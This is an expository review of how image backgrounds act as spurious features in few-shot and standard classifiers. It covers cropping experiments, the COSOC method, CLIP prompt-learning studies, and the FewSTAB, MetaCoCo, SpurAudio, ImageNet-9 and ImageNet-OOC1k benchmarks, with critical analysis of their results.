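In *Rectifying the Shortcut Learning of Background for Few-Shot Learning*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2021) measured the harm from backgrounds separately in training and in testing. They cropped images by hand to a tight rectangle around the object, using 100 images from each of 27 base classes of miniImageNet and 40 from each of the 20 new classes. They then trained models on full images, on crops, or on a mixture in which each image appeared as a crop half the time, and tested every model on full and cropped images of the new classes.

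They did this with two methods. One was a prototypical network, which trains on episodes. The other, the cosine classifier, learns the base classes by standard training and forms prototypes only at test time. Both compared features by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them, instead of squared distance. This wouldn't help the cow on sand, whose cosine similarity is −0.6 with the cow prototype and 0.6 with the camel prototype. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 5-way tasks:

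| Method | Training images | 1 shot, full | 1 shot, cropped | 5 shots, full | 5 shots, cropped |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cosine classifier | Full | 45.3 | 49.0 | 62.7 | 66.8 |
| Cosine classifier | Cropped | 44.8 | 52.2 | 60.9 | 68.7 |
| Cosine classifier | Half and half | 46.0 | 51.9 | 62.9 | 69.0 |
| Prototypical network | Full | 40.6 | 44.2 | 52.7 | 56.8 |
| Prototypical network | Cropped | 40.3 | 46.9 | 53.3 | 61.2 |
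| Prototypical network | Half and half | 45.3 | 50.7 | 59.2 | 65.0 |

Cropping the test images (both support and query) raised accuracy in all twelve comparisons, by 3.7 to 7.9 points. Training on crops instead of full images added another 1.9 to 4.4 points when the test images were also cropped. On full test images, training on crops lowered the cosine classifier's accuracy by 1.9 points with five support images per class and changed the other results by about half a point or less.

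For the cosine classifier, the mixture roughly matched the better of the two pure training sets on each kind of test image. The prototypical network did about 4 to 6 points better with the mixture than with either pure set. This gain is hard to attribute to backgrounds alone, because the network's training error fell to zero within ten passes through the data on both full images and crops, but much more slowly on the mixture. Luo and colleagues say they don't know what shortcut the crops contain. The mixture may help partly by making the training images more varied, which reduces overfitting of any kind.

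Cropping also makes the object larger and centres it, so the gains in the table may overstate the effect of the background. Luo and colleagues suggest that crop-trained models do worse on full images because they were never trained on small objects. The results for ants, which fill only about a quarter of their pictures, fit this explanation. Training the cosine classifier on crops lowered its accuracy on ants by 5.5 points in full images and raised it by 3.6 points in cropped ones. Size doesn't fully explain the results for dogs, where the losses were largest. Accuracy on malamutes fell by 12.0 points in full images and by 5.7 points in cropped images, where the dog fills the frame. Dalmatians and golden retrievers showed the same pattern.

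A larger set of base images didn't remove the problem. When Luo and colleagues trained the cosine classifier on the full set of 64 base classes, its five-shot accuracy on full images rose from 62.7% to 80.2%, but cropping the test images still added 2.6 points.

### Why the same backgrounds can help or hurt

Luo and colleagues attribute their results to the difference between the base classes and the new ones. Birds often stand on branches and shells often lie on beaches, so a network that learns both classes can use branches and sand to tell them apart. These links don't help when the new classes are guitars and drums, but the network's features still respond to scenery. It may therefore label a guitar "drum" if the setting resembles the one in the support image of a drum.

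In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion for classes that stay the same between training and test. Their networks classified images far better than chance from backgrounds alone. The two findings are compatible because learning to detect a background is different from learning which class it goes with. Networks in both settings learn to detect backgrounds. With familiar classes, they also learn from thousands of training images which class each background usually accompanies, and ordinary test images follow the same pattern. With new classes, they can learn that link only from the support set.

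In the toy example, suppose 90% of cows stand on grass and 90% of camels on sand. A classifier with the score $4o + 8b$ follows the background whenever the two cues disagree, so it is right on 90% of ordinary images, which would be a good result if the animal were blurred beyond recognition. If a one-shot support set instead contains one of the rare camels on grass and one of the rare cows on sand, the prototypes are $(1, -2)$ and $(-1, 2)$, the score is $4o - 8b$, and accuracy is only 10%. The features and the population are the same in both cases.

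New classes can also have typical backgrounds, which would sometimes help even in a few-shot task. The cropping experiment measured only the net effect of backgrounds, which was harmful on miniImageNet. Luo and colleagues contrast this result with results from other networks on other images, so their comparison between training classes and new classes is less direct than their comparison between full and cropped images. Testing one network on full and cropped images of both its training classes and new classes would be more direct.

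### COSOC: finding the object without outlines

Cropping by hand is too slow for most datasets, so Luo and colleagues built a method called COSOC that looks for the object automatically. It assumes that the object is what the images of a class have in common. The first half of the method prepares the base images for training:

1. A network learns by contrastive learning. It receives two altered versions of an image, such as different crops, and must match them to each other among thousands of versions of other images.
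2. The software takes 30 random crops of every base image and computes their features with this network.
3. It groups the crops of each class into clusters and discards any cluster that contains crops from fewer than half of the class's images, since these clusters probably show incidental background.
4. Each crop gets a score between 0 and 1 that is higher the closer its features are to the centre of a remaining cluster. The software keeps the three highest-scoring crops of each image.
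5. A second network then trains on a mixture of full images and these crops, and sees the crops more often when their scores are high.

For example, if the three best crops of an image score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, the network trains on one of them 80% of the time and on the full image 20% of the time. The 80% is divided among the crops in proportion to their scores, so they are used 32%, 24% and 24% of the time.

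Luo and colleagues chose contrastive learning based on a separate test. A contrastive network scored slightly lower than the cosine classifier on full images (78.1% against 80.2% with five support images per class) but higher on hand-cropped ones (85.1% against 82.9%). It therefore seems better at recognising an object once the background is gone, which the clustering step requires. Luo and colleagues conjecture that it relies more on shape.

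The second half of COSOC works on the support and query sets. The software takes seven random crops of each support image and searches for a feature vector $\omega$ that closely matches at least one crop from every support image of the class. With $K$ support images and $v_{k,n}$ as the features of crop $n$ from image $k$, the first such vector is

$$\omega_1 = \arg\max_{\omega}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_{n}\,\cos(\omega, v_{k,n})$$

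The software then removes the best-matching crop of each image and repeats the search until no crops remain. This gives seven vectors per class, ordered from the most to the least widely shared content. The software also takes seven crops of the query image, pairs them with these vectors, and adds up the similarities, giving less weight to later vectors and later matches. It assigns the query image to the class with the highest total. If a class has only one support image, the software can't compare images within the class, so it skips the search and matches the query crops directly to the support crops.

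Using several crops of a test image improves most methods, so a fair comparison gives every method seven crops. These are the results on miniImageNet:

| Method | 1 shot | 5 shots |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cosine classifier | 64.4% | 82.7% |
| With COSOC's training step | 67.2% | 82.8% |
| With both of COSOC's steps | 69.3% | 85.2% |
| With the training step, tested on hand-cropped objects | 72.7% | 87.4% |

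COSOC thus gained 4.9 points with one support image per class and 2.4 with five. With one image, this was more than half of the improvement that the training step and perfect cropping achieved together; with five, it was about half. COSOC also outperformed three general programs that find the most eye-catching part of a picture. Two of them clearly lowered accuracy when the researchers used them to crop the test images. These programs can pick the wrong object, such as the man in a picture of a man walking a dog.

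COSOC's assumption is weakest when the background is systematically linked to the class. If more than half of the cow images in the training set show grass, the grass cluster also passes the filter in step 3. The search in the support set has the same weakness if all five support cows stand on grass. The method should therefore work better when backgrounds vary within a class than when they correlate strongly with it.

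### Adapting vision-language models with a few images

Much recent few-shot work starts from CLIP or similar vision-language models, which can classify without support images. CLIP converts a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cow", into features and measures how closely the picture's features match them. The phrase's features serve as the class's prototype, so accidental backgrounds from a support set cannot enter it.

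Backgrounds can still influence CLIP through its original training. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes links between objects and backgrounds, such as zebras in grassland or sharks in water, as a dominant source of spurious correlations in CLIP models. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), removing the background components from CLIP's image features raised its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6% without any training on that dataset's labels. In *Cluster-Aware Prompt Ensemble Learning for Few-Shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2025), CLIP's features for a class formed clusters around shared surroundings such as water, which would pull few-shot prototypes towards the background. However, *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers, and that larger versions did better.

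Engineers often adapt CLIP by prompt learning, which keeps the image and text networks fixed and uses a few labelled images to adjust a small set of numbers that replaces words like "a photo of a". *Concept-Constrained Prompt Learning for Few-Shot CLIP Adaptation* (2026) explains that the learned prompt may overfit the classes it was trained on, so the standard test also measures accuracy on classes from the same dataset that were left out of the adaptation.

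Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FVG-PT*, studied how this adaptation affects the use of backgrounds. They used 16 labelled images per base class and averaged the results over 11 datasets. CoOp in the table is a standard prompt-learning method, and the last two rows add parts of their own method to it:

| Method | Base classes | New classes |
|---|---:|---:|
| CLIP without adaptation | 69.3% | 74.2% |
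| CoOp | 80.9% | 70.0% |
| CoOp, guided towards the object | 82.4% | 63.5% |
| The same, with separate treatment of new classes | 82.4% | 73.6% |

Adaptation raised accuracy on base classes by 11.6 points and lowered it on new classes by 4.2. Heat maps of misclassified images often showed the model attending to the scenery instead of the object, which could mean that backgrounds caused the loss. But Li, Wang and colleagues also compared the model's predictions on whole images with those on the object alone. On Caltech101 and Flowers102, the two datasets for which they show this, the predictions were closer after CoOp adaptation than before. The comparison covers only base classes, but it is evidence that a few labelled images can reduce a pretrained model's use of backgrounds.

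Guiding the model further towards the object improved accuracy on base classes but reduced it on new ones by another 6.6 points. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that backgrounds contain common-sense information that helps with new classes, and that the guidance makes the model ignore it. This seems to contradict the cropping experiment, where removing backgrounds helped with new classes. The results probably differ because the classes here are new only to the adaptation step. CLIP was probably trained on many captioned pictures of them in their usual surroundings, so backgrounds are useful for recognising them, as they are for other familiar classes. Overfitting could also explain part of the drop, because the guidance adds layers trained only on base-class images.

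For new classes, the separate treatment blends CoOp's predictions with those of the original CLIP and leaves out the guidance towards the object, which restores most of the lost accuracy. Accuracy was the same 73.6% when the researchers added this treatment to CoOp without any object guidance, so the recovery comes from CLIP's original knowledge and doesn't show that attending to the object helps with new classes. This accuracy is still slightly below the 74.2% that CLIP achieved without adaptation.

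*Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) comes closer to the explanation by Luo and colleagues. Its method trains several "decoy" prompts alongside the main one to absorb cues that work only for the base classes. On Caltech101, the decoys performed well on base classes and much worse on new ones. They also differed from one another, which suggests that the base classes have several distinct shortcuts. The experiment doesn't establish that these shortcuts are backgrounds.

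Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background*, work on recognising images that belong to none of the known classes. They criticise earlier CLIP-based methods for suppressing every background patch equally, although some patches affect the prediction more than others, and instead weight each patch individually. They also correct for parts of the object that resemble other classes, which cause errors that cropping out the background would not fix.

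## Tests that tie an attribute to each class in the few training images

Ordinary few-shot tests draw support and query images at random from the same pool, so both usually show the typical background of their class, and these tests can't measure how much a model relies on it. Support sets with unusual backgrounds lower the average score, but so do blurred pictures, odd poses and similar-looking classes, and the average doesn't separate these causes.

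Three benchmarks published since 2024 control what the support and query examples share. FewSTAB and MetaCoCo use photographs, and SpurAudio uses sounds.

### How FewSTAB builds a task

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers*, describe FewSTAB, a program that builds biased tasks from any existing collection of test images. Nobody has to label the backgrounds by hand:

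1. A captioning model writes a short description of every test image. The program keeps the nouns and adjectives, such as "table", "wooden" and "green", as the image's attributes.
2. The program draws five classes at random and picks an attribute for each, also at random. The attribute must occur in some of the class's images but not in all of them.
3. It chooses support images that all have their own class's attribute and none of the attributes picked for the other four classes.
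4. It chooses query images that lack their own class's attribute but have at least one of the other four.
5. Among the query images that qualify, it keeps those with the fewest other common attributes.

Suppose every vase in the support set is blue and every bowl is green. The test then uses green vases as queries, and a model that has learned to classify by colour will label them as bowls.

The last step is there because a model might still recognise a green vase by some attribute that nobody controlled, such as a wooden table under most of the vases. The program therefore gives each qualifying image $x$ the score

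$$s(x) = \sum_{a} p_a$$

where the sum covers the image's other attributes and $p_a$ is the share of qualifying images that have attribute $a$. If 40% of them show a table and 20% something wooden, an image with both attributes and no others scores 0.6. The program keeps the images with the lowest scores. If too few images qualify in step 4, it also accepts images that merely lack their own class's attribute.

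### Accuracy on the worst class

Zheng and colleagues don't report average accuracy as their main result. They find the class with the lowest accuracy in each task and average that figure over all $N$ tasks:

$$\text{wAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\,\min_{c}\, M_c(t)$$

Here $M_c(t)$ is the accuracy on the query images of class $c$ in task $t$. This metric can depend on a different class in every task, whereas worst-group accuracy compares the same few groups throughout a dataset.

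Taking the minimum accuracy across classes makes the scores look low. With five classes and 15 query images per class, random guessing scores about 9% on this metric, not 20%. A model with a true accuracy of 60% on every class scores about 45%, because the measured accuracy of at least one class usually falls below 60% by chance.

Zheng and colleagues tested ten methods on 3,000 tasks, all with a ResNet-12. The images came from miniImageNet, tieredImageNet (a larger ImageNet subset with 160 test classes) and 50 bird species in CUB. The table gives worst-class accuracy (%) on random and biased tasks with five support images per class. ProtoNet is the prototypical network. RFS trains a simple classifier on the features of a fixed network, DN4 compares small regions of images, and BOIL readjusts the network's feature layers for each task.

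| Method | miniImageNet, random | miniImageNet, biased | tieredImageNet, random | tieredImageNet, biased | CUB, random | CUB, biased |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ProtoNet | 51.95 | 32.07 | 62.53 | 30.95 | 75.68 | 60.06 |
| RFS | 55.66 | 36.85 | 62.71 | 31.15 | 74.33 | 54.98 |
| DN4 | 42.68 | 27.60 | 40.63 | 16.07 | 73.58 | 59.25 |
| BOIL | 15.21 | 13.09 | 18.55 | 14.90 | 21.33 | 19.17 |

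All ten methods scored lower on the biased tasks, on every dataset and with both one and five support images per class.

The drop in score from random to biased tasks is a better guide to a method's reliance on the attributes than its score on the biased tasks alone, which Zheng and colleagues treat as a sign of robustness. BOIL had the lowest five-shot score of the ten methods on the biased miniImageNet tasks, but the bias lowered its score by only 2.1 points, the smallest drop. Its average accuracy on ordinary tasks was 72.8%, close to ProtoNet's 74.5%, so it was already failing badly on one class per task before the program introduced any bias. However, a method that already scores very low on random tasks has little room to drop further.

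### How much of the drop the planted attributes explain

To see which part of the design matters, Zheng and colleagues built five-shot tasks with only some of the steps. The table shows the resulting drop in worst-class accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the ten methods:

| Support images | Query images | miniImageNet | tieredImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share an attribute | Lack that attribute | 5.13 | 10.92 | 4.75 |
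| Share an attribute | Also have another class's attribute | 13.30 | 24.19 | 13.27 |
| Share an attribute | Also have few other common attributes | 15.05 | 26.12 | 14.72 |
| Random | Same selection as in the row above | 6.67 | 15.75 | 7.94 |

Removing the familiar attribute hurt performance somewhat, but replacing it with one tied to another class hurt it much more. One would expect this if the models use the attributes, since a misleading cue should cause more errors than a missing one.

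Zheng and colleagues include the last row to show that their support sets make the tasks harder than random ones do. The row is also a useful control, because nobody has planted a pattern in the random support images for the model to learn. Between 44% and 60% of the full drop still remains, so the selected query images must also be harder for other reasons. The last step may favour unusual or unclear pictures, because a caption that mentions few common things may come from a picture that the captioning model failed to recognise.

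The planted pattern adds 8.4 points to the drop on miniImageNet, 10.4 on tieredImageNet and 6.8 on CUB. This effect is substantial, but it is only about half of the reported drop. Some of the rest could still come from spurious features, because a random support set will often contain an attribute that is common in its class.

Backgrounds are also not the only cause of the effect. In one bird task, the support image of a mallard had a sandy background, while the query mallards were on water, like the support image of a Baltimore oriole. The background was therefore misleading, as it is for a cow photographed on a beach. But an attribute can also be part of the object, such as the colour of a vase. The captions are not always reliable either. In another task, the attribute "cup" was tied to a different class, but a cup also appeared in the support image of eggnog, so a model that relied on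 cups would have done well on the eggnog pictures.

Core features can also end up among the attributes when captions omit them. Every bird has a beak, so the rule in step 2 should exclude "beak", but if only some captions include it, it can pass as an attribute that only some birds have. Zheng and colleagues noticed this when they switched to a second captioning model, BLIP, whose captions included more bird parts. The biased CUB tasks then became easier, and ProtoNet's five-shot score rose from 60.06% to 64.67%.

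### Whether the biased test changes the ranking

A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests rank the methods identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The correlation between rankings on random and biased tasks was 0.96 to 1.00 with one support image per class and 0.90 to 0.95 with five. Zheng and colleagues conclude from the lower five-shot values that FewSTAB reveals new patterns of robustness. This seems too strong, since even at a correlation of 0.90, the ranking on random tasks largely predicts the ranking on biased ones.

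The biased test narrowed the gaps between the best methods. On tieredImageNet with five shots, the top five methods on random tasks scored within 3.1 percentage points of each other. On the biased tasks, the same five all scored between 30.3% and 31.2%.

The ranking of methods was also nearly the same whichever captioning model supplied the attributes (correlation at least 0.98), even though each model found only about a third of the other's attributes on miniImageNet. Zheng and colleagues present this as evidence that the benchmark is reliable. It may equally mean that the ranking mostly reflects how good each method is in general, since changing most of the attributes barely affects it.

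### Why the gap grows from one shot to five

On miniImageNet, the average drop was about 7 points with one support image per class and 15 with five. The larger drop could mean that additional support images make models more dependent on spurious features, but two other explanations also fit.

Part of the difference comes from how the tasks are built. A single support image has dozens of properties, all equally associated with its class, so planting one more attribute changes little because the model cannot tell it apart from the rest. The link between attribute and class is much clearer when five images share the attribute but differ in most other ways.

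The other explanation is that ProtoNet's one-shot score had less room to fall. On miniImageNet it fell from 21.96% to 14.03%, and it could hardly have fallen by 20 points when random guessing scores 9%. The biased tasks removed about 60% of ProtoNet's one-shot performance above chance and 46% of its five-shot performance above chance, so the one-shot loss was proportionally larger. ProtoNet's score on biased tasks also more than doubled from one shot to five (14.03% to 32.07%), so the extra images helped overall even though they all carried the misleading attribute.

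### MetaCoCo: photographs sorted by context

In *MetaCoCo*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected new photographs by searching the web for combinations of a class and a context, such as "dog on grass". They downloaded about a million images. Two annotators checked each one, and the researchers kept only those both accepted. The checking took around 2,500 hours and left 175,637 images of 100 classes in 155 contexts. The 64 classes with the most images are for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing.

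Zhang and colleagues measured how spurious the MetaCoCo dataset is by calculating the cosine similarity between CLIP's features for each image and for its class name. The average was 0.142 for MetaCoCo, compared with 0.164 to 0.266 for 17 other datasets (0.211 for miniImageNet). They argue that the contexts weaken the direct link between the image and its label.

This is weak evidence of a spurious correlation. Small objects, vague class names or unusual picture styles would also lower the similarity. More importantly, the measure doesn't test whether certain contexts appear more often with certain classes, and scenery that is equally common in every class can't be a spurious feature.

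Five-shot accuracies on MetaCoCo range from 50.5% to 72.4% across the main methods tested. These are ordinary averages, so random guessing would score 20%. ProtoNet with a ResNet-12 reached 59.5%, about 15 points below the 74.5% that Zheng and colleagues measured for the same method and type of network on miniImageNet. Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences to spurious correlations, but the two datasets also have different classes. MetaCoCo's test classes include curtains, clouds, sinks and picture frames, which may be harder to tell apart.

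A comparison within MetaCoCo avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues tested models on tasks whose support and query images had the same contexts and on tasks whose contexts differed. The models did better when the contexts matched. The researchers present this result only as a chart, although it is much stronger evidence than the overall accuracies.

Many of the contexts aren't backgrounds. Dogs do have backgrounds as contexts, such as grass, water and snow, but they are a training class. Of the 497 pictures of forks, a test class, 274 have the context "silver", 118 "metal" and 48 "plastic", and the other 57 have colours. The contexts for T-shirts are all colours. A task with silver forks in the support set and plastic ones in the query set tests whether a model can handle a change in the object's own appearance, rather than whether it can ignore the background.

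Methods designed for related problems gave little benefit. Interventional few-shot learning, which uses ideas from causal inference to reduce spurious correlations, improved only one of four methods on MetaCoCo with five shots, by 1.0 point. On FewSTAB's biased miniImageNet tasks, it improved three of the same four, by 1.0 to 3.2 points. Adding training tasks such as predicting an image's rotation changed ProtoNet's five-shot accuracy on MetaCoCo by −3.5 to +1.5 points.

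### SpurAudio: the same test with sounds

Changing a photograph's background requires an outline of the object, but changing a sound's background only requires adding another recording. Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) used this in *SpurAudio* to control events and backgrounds separately. They took recordings from five public collections and paired each of 38 event classes with four unrelated background sounds. For example, they mixed pig sounds with church bells, idling engines, rain and sirens.

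Each clip lasts five seconds, and the background is 8 decibels quieter than the event, which is typical of noisy everyday settings. Two annotators rated whether both sounds in a mixture were audible and clearly distinct, and the researchers kept 16,378 of the 50,116 mixtures. The software then converts each clip to a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each frequency is at each moment, so that ordinary image networks can classify it.

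In matched tasks, the support and query clips of a class share backgrounds. In mismatched tasks, the backgrounds differ between support and query clips, and one class's backgrounds may also occur with another class. The table gives average five-shot accuracy in per cent for some of the methods. CLAP is a large network pretrained on sounds paired with text. BPA and Proto-LP are transductive methods, which process all the unlabelled query clips together before classifying any of them.

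| Network | Method | Matched | Mismatched | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-12 | ProtoNet | 79.34 | 68.89 | 10.45 |
| ResNet-12 | R2D2 | 79.59 | 66.21 | 13.38 |
| ResNet-12 | BPA | 78.70 | 73.30 | 5.40 |
| ResNet-12 | DN4 | 84.14 | 78.42 | 5.72 |
| CLAP | ProtoNet | 95.30 | 86.98 | 8.32 |
| CLAP | BPA | 96.38 | 86.89 | 9.49 |
| CLAP | Proto-LP | 97.43 | 95.68 | 1.75 |

CLAP, a large pretrained network, raised accuracy but didn't remove the problem. With it, ProtoNet's error rate still rose from 4.7% to 13.0%. CLAP's results are also weaker evidence about learning new classes, because its pretraining data probably included similar sounds.

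Abu Ayoub and colleagues added a third condition in which the query clips had no background. Accuracy was lower than with matched backgrounds but higher than with mismatched ones. The drop from the matched condition is convincing evidence that the models used the background, because the event should be easier to hear without it. The result also agrees with FewSTAB's finding that a misleading cue does more harm than a missing one.

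As with FewSTAB, the ranking of methods changed only moderately. In the published five-shot scores, the rank correlation between matched and mismatched tasks is 0.94 for the 19 methods with a ResNet-12 and 0.80 for the 11 with CLAP. The gap between two methods can still change a lot. With a ResNet-12, R2D2 was 0.9 points ahead of BPA on matched tasks but 7.1 points behind it on mismatched ones, so choosing between them by their ordinary scores would have favoured the less robust method.

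The gap again grew with the number of shots. The mismatch lowered the accuracy of ProtoNet with a ResNet-12 by 3.97 points when each class had one support clip and by 10.45 points when it had five. A floor effect explains less here, because the one-shot accuracy of 59.49% was far above the 20% expected from guessing. The mismatch removed 10% of the one-shot accuracy above chance and 18% of the five-shot accuracy above chance, so additional clips do seem to increase reliance on backgrounds in this case. But they also raised ProtoNet's accuracy on mismatched tasks from 55.52% to 68.89%, so labelling more clips was still worthwhile. As the number of shots increased to ten, the gap widened and then levelled off.

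Abu Ayoub and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. Adding a background shortened the feature vectors but hardly changed their direction. Their cosine similarity to the average clean clip of the class fell by at most 0.025. Methods that compare only directions should therefore be more robust than methods that also use length. This was true for a small four-layer network, where the drop was 5.97 points for a cosine classifier and 12.65 for a similar classifier without cosine similarity. With a ResNet-12, however, the drops were 11.21 and 10.84 points, so the cosine classifier no longer had an advantage. Abu Ayoub and colleagues suggest that deeper networks mix background information into the direction as well. A small average change in direction could also be enough to cause errors when two classes are close together.

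### What each benchmark can establish

SpurAudio gives the clearest evidence that a changed background causes the errors, because its designers chose the background of every clip. But it has only eight test classes, which allow 56 different sets of five, so thousands of tasks repeat the same combinations. The mixtures also lack the echoes and spatial cues of real recordings, and results for pigs and sirens in audio may not hold for cows and grass in images.

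FewSTAB and MetaCoCo use real photographs, which makes them more relevant to image classifiers, but neither can show the same object against a different background. When accuracy drops, the objects in the query images have changed as well as the backgrounds. FewSTAB's random support sets allow a rough correction for this. People checked MetaCoCo's context labels, which should make them more accurate than automatic captions, but the benchmark's main results lack a matched comparison.

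None of the three shows how often such links arise by accident. A small random support set will often contain some accidental link, but FewSTAB requires a different attribute for each of the five classes and query images that break those links. Its five-shot scores are therefore best treated as results under deliberately bad conditions, and they probably overstate the errors a user would see with a random set of labelled images.

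## Measuring background reliance with recombined images

Researchers can change a photograph's background without changing the object by cutting the object out and pasting it onto another scene, as Sagawa and colleagues did for Waterbirds. If the classifier's prediction then changes, either the new background or the pasting caused the change.

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, tried a simpler version with AlexNet, an early deep network, by covering the object in each ImageNet picture with a black rectangle. With 1,000 classes to choose from, a network trained on these pictures correctly classified 14.4% of test pictures covered in the same way, compared with 3.8% for a network trained on ordinary pictures. The backgrounds therefore contained more information than the ordinary network used, although the unfamiliar rectangles may also have lowered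 its accuracy.

### ImageNet-9

Most later tests resemble ImageNet-9, which Xiao and colleagues built in 2020. They grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They used a program to trace the outlines of the objects, removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand, and then made seven altered versions of the test images.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on ImageNet's pictures of the nine classes. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

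| Object | Background | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Unchanged | Black | – | 84.1 |
| Unchanged | From the same class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Unchanged | From a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Unchanged | From the next class on the list | – | 71.2 |
| Replaced by strips of background | Unchanged | 17.8 | 43.6 |
| Replaced by a black rectangle | Unchanged | – | 34.0 |
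| Replaced by a black silhouette | Unchanged | – | 55.8 |

Xiao and colleagues measure reliance on the background by the drop from same-class to random-class backgrounds, which they call the BG-gap:

$$\text{BG-gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{same class}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random class}}$$

The gap is $82.3 - 76.3 = 6.0$ points for the network trained on ImageNet and $89.9 - 75.6 = 14.3$ points for the one trained on nine classes. The other types of network tested had gaps of 8 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes.

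However, the two ResNet-50s were about equally accurate on random backgrounds. The nine-class network had the larger gap because it did better when the background fitted the object. A smaller BG-gap therefore doesn't guarantee fewer errors when objects appear in unusual places. It's also unclear why training on ImageNet narrows the gap. Dividing the nine classes into 144 narrower ones reduced it by only 2.3 points, and enlarging the training set hardly reduced it.

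### Why the baseline is also a pasted image

Pasting an object onto a new background leaves rough edges and small traces of the old background around it, and these can cause errors whatever the new background shows. Same-class and random-background images both have these flaws, so using same-class images as the baseline, instead of the original photographs, removes most of this effect. Moving objects to same-class backgrounds lowered the ImageNet ResNet-50's accuracy by 13.9 points and the nine-class ResNet-50's by 6.4. Comparing random backgrounds with the originals includes these losses and hides the difference in background reliance, because the total drops are almost the same, at 19.9 and 20.7 points.

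Same-class backgrounds aren't a perfect baseline either. The class "bird" covers 52 ImageNet classes, so a duck may end up in front of a forest. That background could mislead a network that has learned the 52 classes separately, which would lower its same-class accuracy and make its BG-gap look too small.

*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) reports a similar control for pasted birds, comparing swaps between land and water with swaps between two scenes of the same type. In three vision-language encoders, changing the type of scene moved the score for the original answer 1.4 to 1.7 times as far as swapping scenes of the same type. Replacing one lake with another therefore also has a considerable effect, which a test without this control would count as reliance on the type of background.

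When Xiao and colleagues trained networks on backgrounds alone, the networks reached about 40% to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for random guessing. Some of that accuracy may come from the object's size, because the covered area remains recognisable and some classes tend to fill more of the picture than others. To estimate this effect, the researchers took a network trained only on objects against black and tested it on background-only images, where it scored about 23%. A network trained on images with random backgrounds scored only about 15%, so the effect depends on whether training makes size easy to read. Even in the worse case, size accounts for about 12 points above chance, less than half of the background-trained networks' margin over chance.

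### Worst-case backgrounds and images that need their background

Xiao and colleagues also looked for the most harmful background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, they found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. The most misleading insect background made the network classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

The 87.5% figure comes from a search for failures, so it is weak evidence of how often a network fails on a typical background. For example, if each of 1,000 backgrounds had an independent 0.2% chance of fooling the network on a given object, about 86% of objects would have at least one background that fooled it, although 99.8% of pairings would be harmless. The insect background is more worrying because it alone misled the network about half of the time.

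They also found that about 35% of images needed their background, meaning that the network classified the original correctly but failed when the object appeared on a random background. This figure probably overstates the need for the right background, because pasting also causes errors. The network in this analysis, trained on about 45,000 images, had an accuracy of 86.0% on the originals and 73.8% on images with same-class backgrounds. At least 12% of the images therefore changed from correct to incorrect even though the new background came from the right class.

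### Better networks read backgrounds better and depend on them less

Among networks trained on ImageNet, the more accurate ones generally did better on background-only images and had smaller BG-gaps. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, found the same pattern in 32 networks. With the object painted white, a ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 0.9%, while a much larger network trained on about a billion images reached 5.9%. But the stronger networks lost less accuracy when plain or textured backgrounds replaced the real ones.

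These trends are compatible because a network can get better at using both the object and the background. Suppose the score in the toy model changes from $o + 1.5b$ to $4o + 3b$. The weight on the background doubles, but the score for a cow on sand rises from $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ to $4 - 3 = 1$, so the answer changes from wrong to right. Background-only accuracy measures whether a network can use the background, while the BG-gap is closer to measuring whether the background outweighs the object.

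### From matching and mismatched to a scale of distance

ImageNet-9 treats backgrounds from all wrong classes as equally unsuitable, although a wolf's background probably suits a dog better than a trumpet. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) instead use a scale of how well a background suits an object. Their benchmark, ImageNet-OOC1k, has 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 ImageNet classes and 1,137 backgrounds. People removed the original object from each background using an inpainting program, which fills the gap with plausible scenery. The main test combines the objects with 260 of the backgrounds to make 953,862 images.

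The scale comes from the last layer of trained classifiers, which holds a list of weights $u_i$ for each class $i$. Two classes are close if their weights point in similar directions:

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|}$$

Bersch and colleagues put this distance on a common scale across ten classifiers and then average it. For each background, they rank the classes by their distance from the object it originally contained. If that object was a hen, other birds rank near the top.

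All 35 models tested became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points between the 25 nearest ranks and the 25 farthest, with an average drop of 14.5. The models included convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, so the weakness isn't limited to one design.

The position and size of the pasted objects hardly varied with distance. Adjusting for both, and for how hard each background and cut-out was, reduced the average drop to 9.9 points. In a separate sample, adjusting for visible edges around the object made almost no difference. Most of the raw drop therefore remains after adjustment, but about a third may reflect which cut-outs appear at which distance.

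The trend is also an average over 260 very different backgrounds. Accuracy fell with distance on 184 of them and rose on the other 76. Natural scenes were more common among the backgrounds with a strong decline, while rising accuracy was more common in surroundings such as rooms and roads. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes create stronger expectations about what belongs there, but haven't tested this.

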